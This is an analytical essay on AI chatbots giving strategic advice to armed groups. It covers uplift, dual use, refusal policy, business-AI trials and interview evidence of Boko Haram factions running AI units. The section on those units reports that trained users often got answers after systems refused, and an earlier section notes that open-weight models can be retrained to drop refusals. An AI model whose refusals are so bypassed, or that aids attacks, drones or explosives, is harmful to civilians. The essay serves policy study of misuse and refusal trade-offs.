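# AI Strategic Advice to Armed Groups: Uplift, Dual Use and Refusal

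## Armed groups, strategic advice and the question of uplift

An armed group is an organisation outside the state that uses or threatens violence for political or economic ends. The term includes rebels, militias and some gangs and cartels. Besides fighting, their leaders bargain with governments, hold alliances together and decide how to respond when a ceasefire collapses or a commander changes sides. Any leader with a phone can now ask an AI chat system about these problems. Mediators trying to end the fighting and civilians living under a group's control can do the same, and they often ask nearly the same questions as the leaders.

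That overlap is awkward for AI developers. A developer may want to help people make peace but not to help anyone practise coercion, which means getting others to comply by using or threatening harm. The text of a conversation may not show which of the two is happening.

### Which groups, and how many

*Engaging Non-State Armed Groups*, a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, covers guerrillas, pro-government militias, jihadists and organised crime, and warns that estimates of their number vary widely with the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which talks to armed groups to reach the people around them, defines an armed group broadly, as any group that is not a state but can cause violence of humanitarian concern. Using that definition, *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) counted more than 380 groups, over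 130 of them legally parties to an armed conflict. About 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest, including 74 million in areas under their full control.

Many of these groups resemble small governments. In the ICRC's survey, 85% taxed people, policed them or provided some public service, and a third settled disputes or ran some form of justice. Of the groups that held territory, 81% had held it for four years or more. Their leaders therefore tend to have a good deal of political experience before they ask a chatbot for advice.

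The March 23 Movement (M23) in eastern Congo is a classic rebel group. According to IISS, it seized two provincial capitals in early 2025 with direct support from Rwanda's army, set up its own administration, and became the subject of two separate peace efforts, one mediated by the United States and the other by Qatar. Profit may motivate groups such as Viv Ansanm, a gang coalition in Haiti, but their activity is also political and raises the same problems of bargaining and alliance. *When Crime Becomes Terror*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Haitian gangs that restrict people's movements and hand out food and cash, and Mexican cartels that finance candidates for office.

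### Designation

A designated group is an armed group that a government has formally listed as terrorist, so that helping it may be a crime. The American list matters most here because so many AI developers are American. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) sets out, the Secretary of State may list an organisation that

- is foreign;
- engages in terrorism, or keeps the capability and intent to do so; and
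- threatens the security of US nationals or the country's defence, foreign relations or economic interests.

Once a group is on the list, anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives it "material support" commits an offence. The term includes training and expert advice.

For most of its history, the US list of foreign terrorist organisations held groups with political aims, such as al-Qaeda or Peru's Shining Path. Then, in February 2025, the State Department added six Mexican cartels and two transnational gangs. *The United States Designates Criminal Organizations as “Terrorists” for the First Time* (2025), a note on international law, points out that the announcement did not explain how these groups met the legal definition of terrorism. By September 2025 the list had 81 entries, twelve of them Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups. Fourteen months later there were 22 such groups,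 according to *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the radio station 95.5 WSB. The wider list has also grown. *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, added eighteen organisations in its first update since June 2025.

Groups also come off the list, and sometimes go back on. The State Department designated Yemen's Houthi movement in January 2021, removed it the next month and restored it in March 2025. An AI system that relied only on the American list would have changed its answer to a Houthi official three times in little over four years. Bamber-Zryd also found that states had listed as terrorist only 26% of the armed groups operating in their territory. A group can therefore easily be dangerous without being designated, or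 the reverse.

### Strategic, tactical and technical advice

Strategic advice concerns a group's aims, bargaining, alliances and handling of crises. For example, a leader might ask an AI, "The government will free forty prisoners if we stop shelling for a month. Should we accept?" Tactical advice concerns a single operation, as in "Which of these two roads should we block when the convoy comes?" Technical advice concerns building or operating a device, as in "How do we get this drone to carry a heavier load?"

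The difference matters because technical and tactical requests usually have an identifiable dangerous part, such as a design, quantity, place or time, that a developer can try to keep its system from supplying. Strategic advice has no such part. It consists mostly of general knowledge about how people bargain and fall out, which is also found in business-school courses, politicians' memoirs and handbooks for diplomats, so it is hard to identify a sentence that should be secret.

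Strategic advice can also help a group militarily. Whether to accept a disarmament deal is a strategic choice, but the reason for accepting may be military. IISS recounts how M23's predecessor, the National Congress for the Defence of the People, formally disarmed but hid its heavy weapons for the next round of fighting. An adviser who helped that group present itself well in the negotiations would have given only strategic advice, but would also have helped it prepare for war.

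People already give armed groups strategic advice, some of them to promote peace. *Ending Armed Conflicts* (Knight, 2024) proposes doing this deliberately. Unlike a mediator, Knight's adviser would work with only one party, helping it look for non-violent ways to reach its original goals. Knight would offer this to designated groups and gangs as well as conventional rebels. Much of the advice concerns ceasefires, which the adviser would present to the group as a source of political advantage.

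Knight observes that armed groups rarely seek outside advice and value it only when it does not seem opposed to their goals. This is compatible with the ICRC's experience, where a group's own reluctance ruled out contact in just 2% of cases, because agreeing to talk to the Red Cross is very different from asking an outsider what to do. Perhaps few commanders will consult a chatbot, then. But they may have avoided advisers because advisers have their own interests and might disclose what they learn, in which case a chatbot may seem safer. Knight's paper deals only with human advisers, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

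### How AI systems answer and refuse

An AI chat system runs on a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, having learned from enormous quantities of text. The developer trains the model further to follow instructions and to decline requests that the developer's refusal policy prohibits. This training is not fully reliable. The model may answer a forbidden request if it is reworded, and may refuse an innocent one. Many developers add separate filters that scan questions and answers, and some close the accounts of people who break the rules. A system can also give a graded response, which offers some help but withholds the parts most likely to cause harm. For example, it might explain how coalitions share out posts but decline to suggest punishments for deserters. The system ordinarily cannot check who is asking. It has only the conversation, including whatever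 users say about themselves, and possibly some account history.

Filters and account closures also depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, then run and alter them outside the developer's control. A group that runs one on its own machine needs no account and leaves no record with a company. It can retrain the model to stop refusing, or find a copy that someone else has retrained.

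### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is how much better a group does with AI advice than with the best alternative it would otherwise have used. Suppose a commander with five allied factions follows a chatbot's advice and keeps four of them. If he would have kept four by trusting his own judgement, the uplift is zero, even if the advice sounded shrewd. If he would have kept two, the uplift is two factions. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody sees both outcomes for the same commander.

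The advice an armed group can get without a chatbot varies enormously. M23 has had the backing of a national army. CSIS reports an allegation that a former head of Haiti's presidential security has been training gang members to confront the police, so even a street gang may have professional help with tactics. A small militia a few months old may have no one to advise it. The same chatbot would probably add little for M23 and perhaps a lot for the new militia, but this is a guess about where uplift would be largest and isn't evidence that it exists.

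Uplift to an armed group can also benefit people outside it. Knight describes how the Basque group ETA, after peace talks collapsed in 2007, debated its way to a new strategy of political engagement and demobilisation, put disbandment to a vote of its members and dissolved itself in 2018. If an AI system had helped ETA's leaders win that debate, the help would count as uplift to a designated group, but most people would welcome it.

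Dual use is therefore important: the same advice can serve both peaceful and violent ends. Export officials use the term for goods, such as machine tools, that have both civil and military buyers. They can at least ask where a machine is going. Advice on how to keep a coalition together can be used for either end, and the reader may not have decided yet which it will be.

### One question from three people

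Consider a single question: "How do we keep our allies from leaving before the talks?"

The first person to type the request is a rebel commander who leads the largest of several factions. Negotiations with the government open in three weeks, and two of his smaller partners suspect he will betray them.

The next case is a United Nations mediator whose allies are the faction leaders and neighbouring governments that have promised to back the peace process. The parties are still settling the agenda and framework before they negotiate anything else. *Mediating the political transformation of non-state armed groups*, a primer on supporting peace processes, calls this stage "talks about talks". If her allies stop supporting the process now, there may be no negotiation.

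The third is a village elder. Six villages have agreed to jointly ask the local commander to clear the mines from their road, but two are wavering because his men have offered them a separate deal. Such requests sometimes succeed. openDemocracy's *Talking to terrorists myth no 6* recounts how the community of Micoahumado, in Colombia, persuaded the National Liberation Army, a guerrilla force on the American list since 1997, to demine the town and the roads around it, although this put the guerrillas at a disadvantage. People in such places often have little choice but to deal with whichever armed group is in control. One person in Cameroon told the Humanitarian Practice Network, "If you consider them your enemy, then you cannot achieve anything."

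Competent advice would be much the same for all three. The first steps would be to find out what each ally fears and what it would get if the negotiations failed, and to agree on a short list of demands that everyone shares. The rest would be to give each ally a say over the matter it cares about most, tell all the allies the same thing at the same time, and make sure that any ally that leaves loses something.

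Only the last item changes much with the reader. For the elder, the penalty for leaving is disgrace among the neighbours, and for the mediator's partners it is losing their place in the process. The commander may take the item as a reason to have somebody shot. A careful system could omit or qualify it, but the rest of the advice would still strengthen him. Whether that is bad depends on what he does next. A coalition that stays together can sign a ceasefire and make its fighters respect it. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) includes the capacity to deliver an agreement among the conditions that make political engagement with a listed group worthwhile. The same coalition can also extract more from the government by threatening renewed war, and will be better organised to fight that war if the talks fail.

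Knowing who was asking would help somewhat, but the commander can claim to be a mediator. An honest mediator may also be asking on the commander's behalf. *Engaging with armed groups* (2010), a guide from the mediation organisation Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, lists "adviser" among the roles a mediator may play towards an armed group.

### Three disputes

People who disagree about how an AI system should handle this question may be disagreeing about different things, one of which is whether the advice helps armed groups at all. Sceptics can argue that a commander who has kept an alliance going for years knows far more about his partners than he could learn from any model, and that general advice about trust and shared demands is easy to find. But a chatbot is cheap, private and available at any hour to groups that have never had an adviser. Any gain in bargaining may shrink or vanish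 if governments and rival groups use the same tools.

Another question is whether anyone can tell harmful requests from helpful ones. The opening question reveals almost nothing about the user's aims, but a user who then asks how to frighten a wavering partner has revealed a good deal. How much weight to put on such follow-ups depends on how often people with violent aims reveal them, and a cautious commander has strong reasons to hide them.

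Whether refusal is right remains disputed. Human mediators have long faced a similar question. The HD Centre's *Engaging Criminal Armed Groups* (2026) acknowledges that dealing with such groups carries ethical, legal and political risks, but argues that avoiding them may prolong the violence and close off chances to improve civilians' lives. An AI's refusal may also hurt the elder most, who has few other places to turn, while the commander can download an open-weight model. A developer might still hold that it should not assist people who kill civilians, even when its help would make little difference. If the group is designated, the law may also limit the developer's choice.

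The answers depend on one another. If uplift is close to zero, refusing the commander protects hardly anyone and still leaves the elder worse off. If uplift is large and the commander's requests are easy to recognise, a developer can refuse him and help the other two. The decision is hardest when the advice works and his requests look like theirs.

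## How advice turns into advantage, and how to measure it

If an armed group has a definite goal, such as getting its prisoners released, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success with AI advice) − P(success with the best alternative the group would otherwise have used)

Suppose, for illustration, that a militia has a 0.33 chance of getting its prisoners back if it consults a chatbot, 0.32 if it relies on books and human advisers, and 0.30 if it has no help. The chatbot adds 0.01 over books and advisers. Comparing it with no help would give 0.03, three times the actual gain, because books and advisers would have supplied the other 0.02 anyway.

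Uplift depends on what the group would have used without the AI. A militia may own a negotiation handbook that nobody opens, and its leaders may distrust every outsider who offers advice. Their chances without the AI are then 0.30, and the AI adds 0.03. Uplift can also be negative. If the leaders stop calling a shrewd former diplomat because the chatbot answers faster, and their chances fall from 0.32 to 0.31, the uplift is −0.01.

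### From an answer to an effect

Advice helps an armed group only if it is sound and people act on it. The leader who asked for it has to believe it and then persuade the rest of the leadership, which may include a deputy whose income comes from checkpoints that a proposed deal would close. Fighters who may be several days' walk away then have to carry it out.

Suppose 60% of the advice is sound, the leadership believes and adopts 30% of the sound advice, and the fighters carry out 50% of what the leadership adopts. Then 9% of the advice is both sound and carried out (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09). A model whose advice was always sound would raise that share to 15%, which is less than the 18% the group would reach with its existing model if a leader got his colleagues to adopt twice as much of the sound advice.

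Bad advice goes through the same steps. If leaders adopt unsound advice as readily as sound advice, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6% of the total, takes effect and probably harms the group. The net gain therefore depends heavily on whether leaders can tell good advice from bad. Human advisers face the same obstacles, and al-Qaeda's affiliates ignored advice even from its central leadership.

### Why strategy is hard to test

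Researchers can test whether AI helps novices with a laboratory procedure by giving a few hundred people the same procedure and soon seeing who succeeds. There are too few armed groups for a similar trial to detect a small uplift. Detecting an uplift of 0.01, from 0.32 to 0.33, would take about 34,000 groups with AI and as many without, assuming the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect. The ICRC counted a little over 380 groups worldwide. If all of them took part, half with AI and half without, the trial could reliably detect only an uplift of about 0.14 or more.

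Opponents also adapt. A government that frees prisoners in return for a one-month truce, then sees the group use the month to rearm, will probably demand more next time. Advice that worked once may therefore fail a few months later, even though the situation looks the same.

Results also come slowly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) notes that nobody can validate a strategic judgement until long after the choice. This is a problem even with small firms: *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera and colleagues, 2026) is a trial registered in May 2026, and its final survey will take place in 2027. A peace process can last much longer, and by the end so much else has changed that it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one piece of advice.

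For most strategic advice to armed groups, the direct evidence consists of accounts of use, such as field reports from Nigeria, which have no comparison group. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a trial that gives AI advisers to randomly chosen militias. Negotiation is a partial exception, because researchers can run the same bargaining exercise many times. For other kinds of advice, the closest controlled evidence comes from business, where people also have rivals, limited money and more options than they can pursue.

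### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. They randomly chose half of the owners to receive an assistant that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a business guide written for firms in developing countries. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups four times about revenue and profit.

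The guide was a realistic alternative because such owners can normally get that kind of help. But hardly anyone seems to have used it. Only one owner mentioned it when describing changes to the business. In effect the trial compared AI with no help, as the comparison of 0.33 with 0.30 did in the militia example, although these owners may well have gone without help otherwise.

On average the assistant had no detectable effect, but results differed between weaker and stronger businesses, a difference the researchers had planned in advance to look for. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the latest version of the paper, reports that owners whose businesses were doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss,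 because in the 2024 draft, which put the loss at 8%, the margin of error for the stronger owners just included zero.

Otis and colleagues found no sign that better owners asked better questions, which would have been the obvious explanation. They trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong, and it was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common group. Using the answers instead of the questions worked no better.

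Stronger and weaker owners differed in the advice they acted on. Each owner received about two dozen suggestions on average. The weaker ones tended to choose generic ideas. Without the assistant, 39% of them mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. A price cut that brings in no new customers loses money. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. The researchers found this pattern by searching the owners' survey answers after the fact, so it is less certain than the split in performance. It is nevertheless their main lesson in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), where they write that on broad problems AI "amplifies the role of human judgment".

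### Plans, forecasts and simulations

Other trials are quicker because they stop before anyone carries out the advice. In December 2024, Camuffo and colleagues (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026) asked 976 managers to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone, then revised it without AI, with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4o, or with a specialised system in which several AI assistants guided them through a method of strategic reasoning. Two experts graded every plan without knowing who had used what.

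Compared with having no AI, the ordinary chatbot improved the plans by 0.26 points on a five-point scale and raised the experts' estimate of the chance of success by 6.2 percentage points. The experts saw no average improvement from the specialised system, but the managers who used it became more confident in their plans. Among managers with doctorates, it raised their own estimate of success by 8 points with no reliable gain in quality. Unearned confidence could harm an armed group, since a commander who overrates his plan may turn down the best offer he will get.

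These were short exercises on a simple problem, and participants did not have to persuade colleagues or spend money. The trial therefore shows that AI can improve a written plan, but it did not test the later steps between advice and effect.

AI systems can also be good judges of other people's plans. Csaszar and colleagues had AI models predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise more. They showed each model every pair of projects twice, in both orders. The best model ranked about 79% of the pairs correctly, against roughly 60% for the best human forecaster among 346 managers and three trained investors. Teams of humans and AI did no better than the best model alone. This is strong evidence that a model can spot a promising venture from a description, but unlike Kickstarter's backers, a government facing a rebel offensive would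 be trying to defeat the forecast.

In another forecasting experiment, reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. A single share is weak evidence, because whether caution improves a forecast depends on which way the price happens to move. Still, measuring uplift requires comparing AI advice with an alternative, and this experiment uses one that almost any commander has, a conversation with peers.

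A simulation can test a series of decisions. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, ran 34 AI models through a business-school exercise about a battery company. Over eight rounds, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one that may replace it. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's sales at the end. Several models from early 2025 scored above the average of 249 MBA students. More advanced models from later that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below it, partly because they protected the established technology and invested too little in the new one.

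Newer models may no longer have this tendency, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is better at mathematics or coding is also a better strategist. A model with the same tendency might advise a commander to keep his checkpoints when he would do better to build a political party.

### Who gains more

Many earlier trials found that AI helped weak performers most. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the type of task. Those trials mostly gave people narrow tasks, such as writing a press release, where a weak writer can use the AI's text almost unchanged. Running a business means choosing among many plausible suggestions, and a person with poor judgement may choose badly. If the same holds for armed groups, AI would help the weakest groups write a better letter to a mediator but might not help them decide what to offer in it.

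*Beyond Black Boxes* gives this some support. Managers with at least ten years' experience improved their plans by 0.42 points when they used the specialised system, although managers in general did not. Most commanders would have an ordinary chatbot instead. With that, the experienced managers' estimated gain was about the same as everyone else's and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper, describes a trial of 515 fast-growing start-ups, all of which could use AI. The researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around it. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms, though we can't tell from this whether those firms were already the strongest when the trial began. The results suggest that access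 to a chatbot may help much less than knowing how to use it.

These findings suggest that a new militia with no advisers may not have the most to gain. It may lack anyone who can recognise a bad suggestion, in which case the advice could leave it worse off. But many of the strong performers in the Kenyan trial were beginners, since the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A new group with a shrewd leader might therefore gain a good deal, and an old one might lose if its leader is poor.

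### From firms to armed groups

A Kenyan shopkeeper can try a suggestion the next morning and drop it a week later, but a commander usually has to persuade his colleagues first and cannot easily undo a broken ceasefire or a quarrel with an ally. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorist groups as generally conservative, often factionalised and short of resources, and says failure can be fatal to them. Such groups would probably adopt less advice than the shopkeepers did and suffer more from their mistakes.

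Secrecy may also lower the quality of the advice. CSIS notes that fear of surveillance discourages terrorist groups from experimenting. It could also discourage a commander from telling a chatbot who his allies are or how much ammunition he has left. Without these details he will mostly get generic suggestions, the sort that hurt the weaker Kenyan owners. Using an open-weight model on his own computer would reduce this problem, if he has someone who can run it.

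Good advice helps an armed group only if the group can carry it out. CSIS argues that AI may make planning more efficient but does not replace an organisation's infrastructure, and that its likely effect on terrorism is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That judgement mainly concerns propaganda and attacks, but a ceasefire also depends on organisation, because commanders must pass on orders and fighters must obey them.

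The effect could be larger than these trials suggest. The Kenyan trial used a model from 2023 and the food-waste trial one from 2024. Today's models are far more capable, and may give sounder advice and be better at asking for the facts needed to make it specific. Both trials were also short, and a group that consulted an AI for years might learn which suggestions to trust.

A small uplift could still matter because the stakes are high. If each of the roughly 380 armed groups became one percentage point more likely to achieve one major aim, about four more would succeed on average. These successes might include both peace agreements and captured towns.

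## What armed groups have used AI advice for

The fullest account of an armed group using AI is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher. The title quotes a former commander in Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought Nigeria's government since 2009. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. The interviewees had belonged to two rival factions: the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

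Before Juelich's interviews, researchers had mostly studied what armed groups and their supporters leave online, so they mostly found propaganda. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". Juelich could ask what happened in the camps because she had worked on the group for almost a decade and had built trust, as she explains in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her interviewees described 2023 and 2024, with one account reaching into 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. They were therefore using much weaker models than today's.

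### The AI units

Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts them at five to twenty people each. The units questioned chat systems, turned the replies into advice for the chain of command and trained commanders to do the same. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions with several companies, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

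Ordinary fighters generally could not use any of these. They passed questions up to a commander or to the unit, and the answers came back down. In a podcast discussion, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich explains that the group relies heavily on coercion and doesn't trust its foot soldiers, so only mid-ranking commanders and above may use AI. It has similar rules for phones and the internet.

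Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and giving commanders practical lessons. One session gathered 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. JAS got its training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading along the routes that have long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics between groups.

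An arrangement like this could make a group much more likely to act on advice, because the people asking for it also give the orders. In the earlier illustration, if leaders adopted twice the share of advice, the group would gain overall but also make twice as many mistakes. Sound advice that leaders adopted would rise from 9% to 18% of the total, and unsound advice from 6% to 12%.

Boko Haram fits Knight's observation that armed groups value outside advice only when it does not seem opposed to their aims. It learned to use AI from people who shared its goals, and its members took those goals for granted in the questions that former members describe. Its enthusiasm for AI is not evidence that a commander would ask a chatbot whether to stop fighting, or would listen to the answer.

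### What the units asked

Nearly all the reported questions were technical or tactical. Former members said they consulted AI before and during attacks, and afterwards to learn what had gone wrong. They asked about captured weapons, explosives, logistics and how to keep operations secret. The systems sometimes refused, but trained users said they could often get an answer anyway.

For some of these questions, we can tell what the group would have done without AI. When fighters captured equipment they didn't recognise, they used to ask contacts elsewhere in the jihadist network and wait for a reply, or wait for a trainer to visit. A chatbot answers at once, so it mainly saves time, which can matter a great deal in war.

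The claim about drones is stronger because the group had already tried the alternatives. Former members told Juelich that the group had long tried to arm drones, with help from the internet and foreign specialists, and that AI supplied the specific answers that finally made it work. Even so, people tend to credit the source they consulted last, and the earlier attempts had presumably taught the group something.

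Advice could be useful to armed groups without being secret or obviously military. A former ISWAP member said that fighters asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the trenches protecting army positions, after seeing motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film. They practised repeatedly and then used the technique in an attack. A stunt rider could have asked the same question, and AI supplied only part of the result, since the idea came from the film and the skill from practice.

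"Trial and error can kill you," one commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." But members also recalled false answers, and said people had died in experiments while apparently following an AI's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the people had misapplied them. The group saw its main limitation as a shortage of members with technical expertise and skill in using AI. This is compatible with the Kenyan trial, in which the benefit of advice seemed to depend on whether recipients could pick out the suggestions worth following.

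### Two hundred fighters, then twenty

Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* gives the account that comes closest to strategic advice. A former fighter, whom it identifies as a member of ISWAP, recalled that the group once sent 200 fighters into an attack because it had plenty of them, and 60 died. The fighter said AI helped the group learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20, and learn more about coordinating small units.

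How many people to send on one raid is a tactical question. A general preference for small units also affects how many recruits a group needs and how long it can keep fighting, so advice to adopt one is partly advice about how to run a war, though it isn't strategic advice in the full sense.

It is also hard to tell from this story whether the advice helped. The group lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent, or 30%, but a force of 20 cannot lose 60 people, so deaths per attack would have fallen even if the advice had been poor. To judge the advice, we would need to know what the smaller units achieved, how many of their members came back, and what the group would have done otherwise. Small, well-coordinated raids are among the oldest ideas in guerrilla warfare, and commanders who had just lost 60 fighters had an obvious reason to think of them. Still, the insurgency had over a decade of experience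 and had sent the 200 anyway, so perhaps it needed someone to suggest smaller raids.

Juelich also says that commanders used AI to think of responses to new counter-terrorism measures. She calls such questions "tactical and strategic", and eNCA writes of "battlefield strategy", both referring to military strategy.

### No reported political use

None of the uses described in HSToday's summary of the study, or in Juelich's discussion with Byman and colleagues, concerns bargaining, alliances, ransom or governing territory. Boko Haram does face such problems. It has split into rival factions, and it claimed responsibility for the mass abduction of students from a school in Kankara in 2020. A group that takes hostages has to decide what to demand and whom to trust to deliver the message.

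Leaders may not ask AI for political advice because they are sure they already understand their rivals, whereas a commander who can't identify a captured weapon knows he needs help. Political advice is also harder to check. A group can test a chatbot's instructions for repairing an engine by seeing whether the engine starts, and a few successes would encourage the group to ask more technical questions. It has no comparable test for a suggested concession.

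But the leaders may have asked AI for such advice without the interviewees knowing. The former members quoted in accounts of the study are fighters and commanders, and leaders who restrict who may use AI would probably also restrict who hears about a ransom negotiation. Juelich studies how terrorist groups misuse AI and what that means for international security, so her conversations may have focused on attacks. One former member told her that whenever something was unclear, "they would ask the AI". If this was even roughly true, someone probably asked about a hostage or a quarrel with an ally at some point.

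The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that armed groups rarely use AI advice for political purposes, and even weaker evidence that such advice would be useless to them. But without such cases, the study cannot show that AI makes armed groups better negotiators or allies, however alarming its findings about attacks are.

### How much difference it made

The study reports what former members of Boko Haram remembered. It does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members may exaggerate the group's sophistication or play down their own part in its violence. Juelich interviewed them about twice each on average, which should have helped her catch inconsistencies, but interviews cannot show how the group would have fared without AI.

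According to a sentence ASIS International quotes from the study, several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares several improvements with one, not a group that has AI with a group that lacks it. Better human trainers might have made the same operations possible, and Boko Haram was getting those at the same time. Juelich herself acknowledges that when a group becomes more powerful, there are too many other possible causes to say clearly that AI was responsible.

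In the same podcast, Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist organisations at American University, says she expects AI to improve some activities of some established groups by 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%. This is an informed guess, and it isn't clear what a 10% improvement in planning, for example, would consist of. She is less certain about new groups that build their methods around AI from the start, since nobody has yet been able to observe one for long.

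Daniel Byman, who hosted that discussion, had reached a similar view in the CSIS brief he wrote with V. S. Subrahmanian, which forecast cumulative rather than revolutionary effects. They expect AI to make less-skilled people modestly more competent, and to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and everyday support for operations.

Juelich agrees that the gains so far are mostly small efficiencies, but she worries that they add up, and that a group may eventually get past a particular obstacle and improve suddenly, as she thinks ISWAP did with drones. Her findings conflict with the CSIS brief on one point. The brief describes terrorist organisations as cautious adopters of technology, but she found two factions that had trained staff, paid accounts and access rules within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Rapid adoption is still compatible with a small effect, as in the many companies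 that have bought AI subscriptions for all their staff but have not yet seen profits from them.

The CSIS brief has no section on negotiation or alliances, so its forecast of modest effects shouldn't be extended to them. Byman and Subrahmanian note in the brief that extremist groups often undermine themselves through brutality, factionalism and incoherent strategy. Good strategic advice would address these failings, and a group that overcame them might gain far more than it would from a slightly better plan of attack. If the group became less brutal as a result, the people living under it would also benefit.

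### Other groups and individual attackers

It's unclear how typical Boko Haram is. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Graig Klein, who studies terrorism there, calls AI a "force multiplier" for what groups can already do. Researchers cited in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) believe that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, used AI to help modify drones. The same article describes supporters of Islamic State sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These uses are again technical or tactical, or are by sympathisers outside the organisation.

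In Somalia, Bacon found that AI was helping the government more than its opponents. The authorities in Mogadishu have installed cameras that track vehicles across the city, which has made it much harder for the jihadist group al-Shabaab to use car bombs there. They have also put cameras in businesses that al-Shabaab taxes or extorts. Frequent American air strikes have led the group to monitor its members' use of phones and the internet, and it is already busy training people to use drones. Bacon thinks al-Shabaab is behind Boko Haram in AI for now, though she does not know everything the group is doing and is not confident this will last.

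Accounts from former members of one side can't be used to detect gains like these by the other side, because a fighter may remember an AI answer that helped but never learn why the next attack failed.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists' use of technology, keeps the broadest public count of incidents. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), written by its director, reports more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The death toll covers all incidents where someone had used AI, and some of those deaths might have happened without it.

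The tracker is also a poor guide to armed groups. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), it covers public cases of terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, which includes attacks by people who belong to no organisation. DW describes one such attacker, a 16-year-old in Finland who used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in 2025. A lone attacker has no coalition to hold together and nobody to negotiate with, so even a complete record of such cases would contain little strategic advice.

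The record is also incomplete. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a legal charge. The record therefore probably greatly undercounts use by groups that control territory. If a teenager in Europe plans an attack, police may seize a phone and a court may publish the messages, but there is usually no court case when an AI unit in the Lake Chad basin answers a commander's question. One such unit could ask more questions in a month than all the individuals in the tracker combined.

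### What developers have reported

Developers are better placed than anyone to see what people ask on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its introduction lists the actors as suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but does not mention rebels or militias. The harms it covers range from fraud and surveillance to conventional weapons development, but do not include strategic advice.

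OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) concerns two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wanted social media posts about American tariffs and data centres, and OpenAI banned the accounts. No armed group appears in that report either. The case shows that a developer can sometimes recognise political work by an organisation, but these users made it easy by uploading internal reports that described their objectives and how they hoped to avoid detection.

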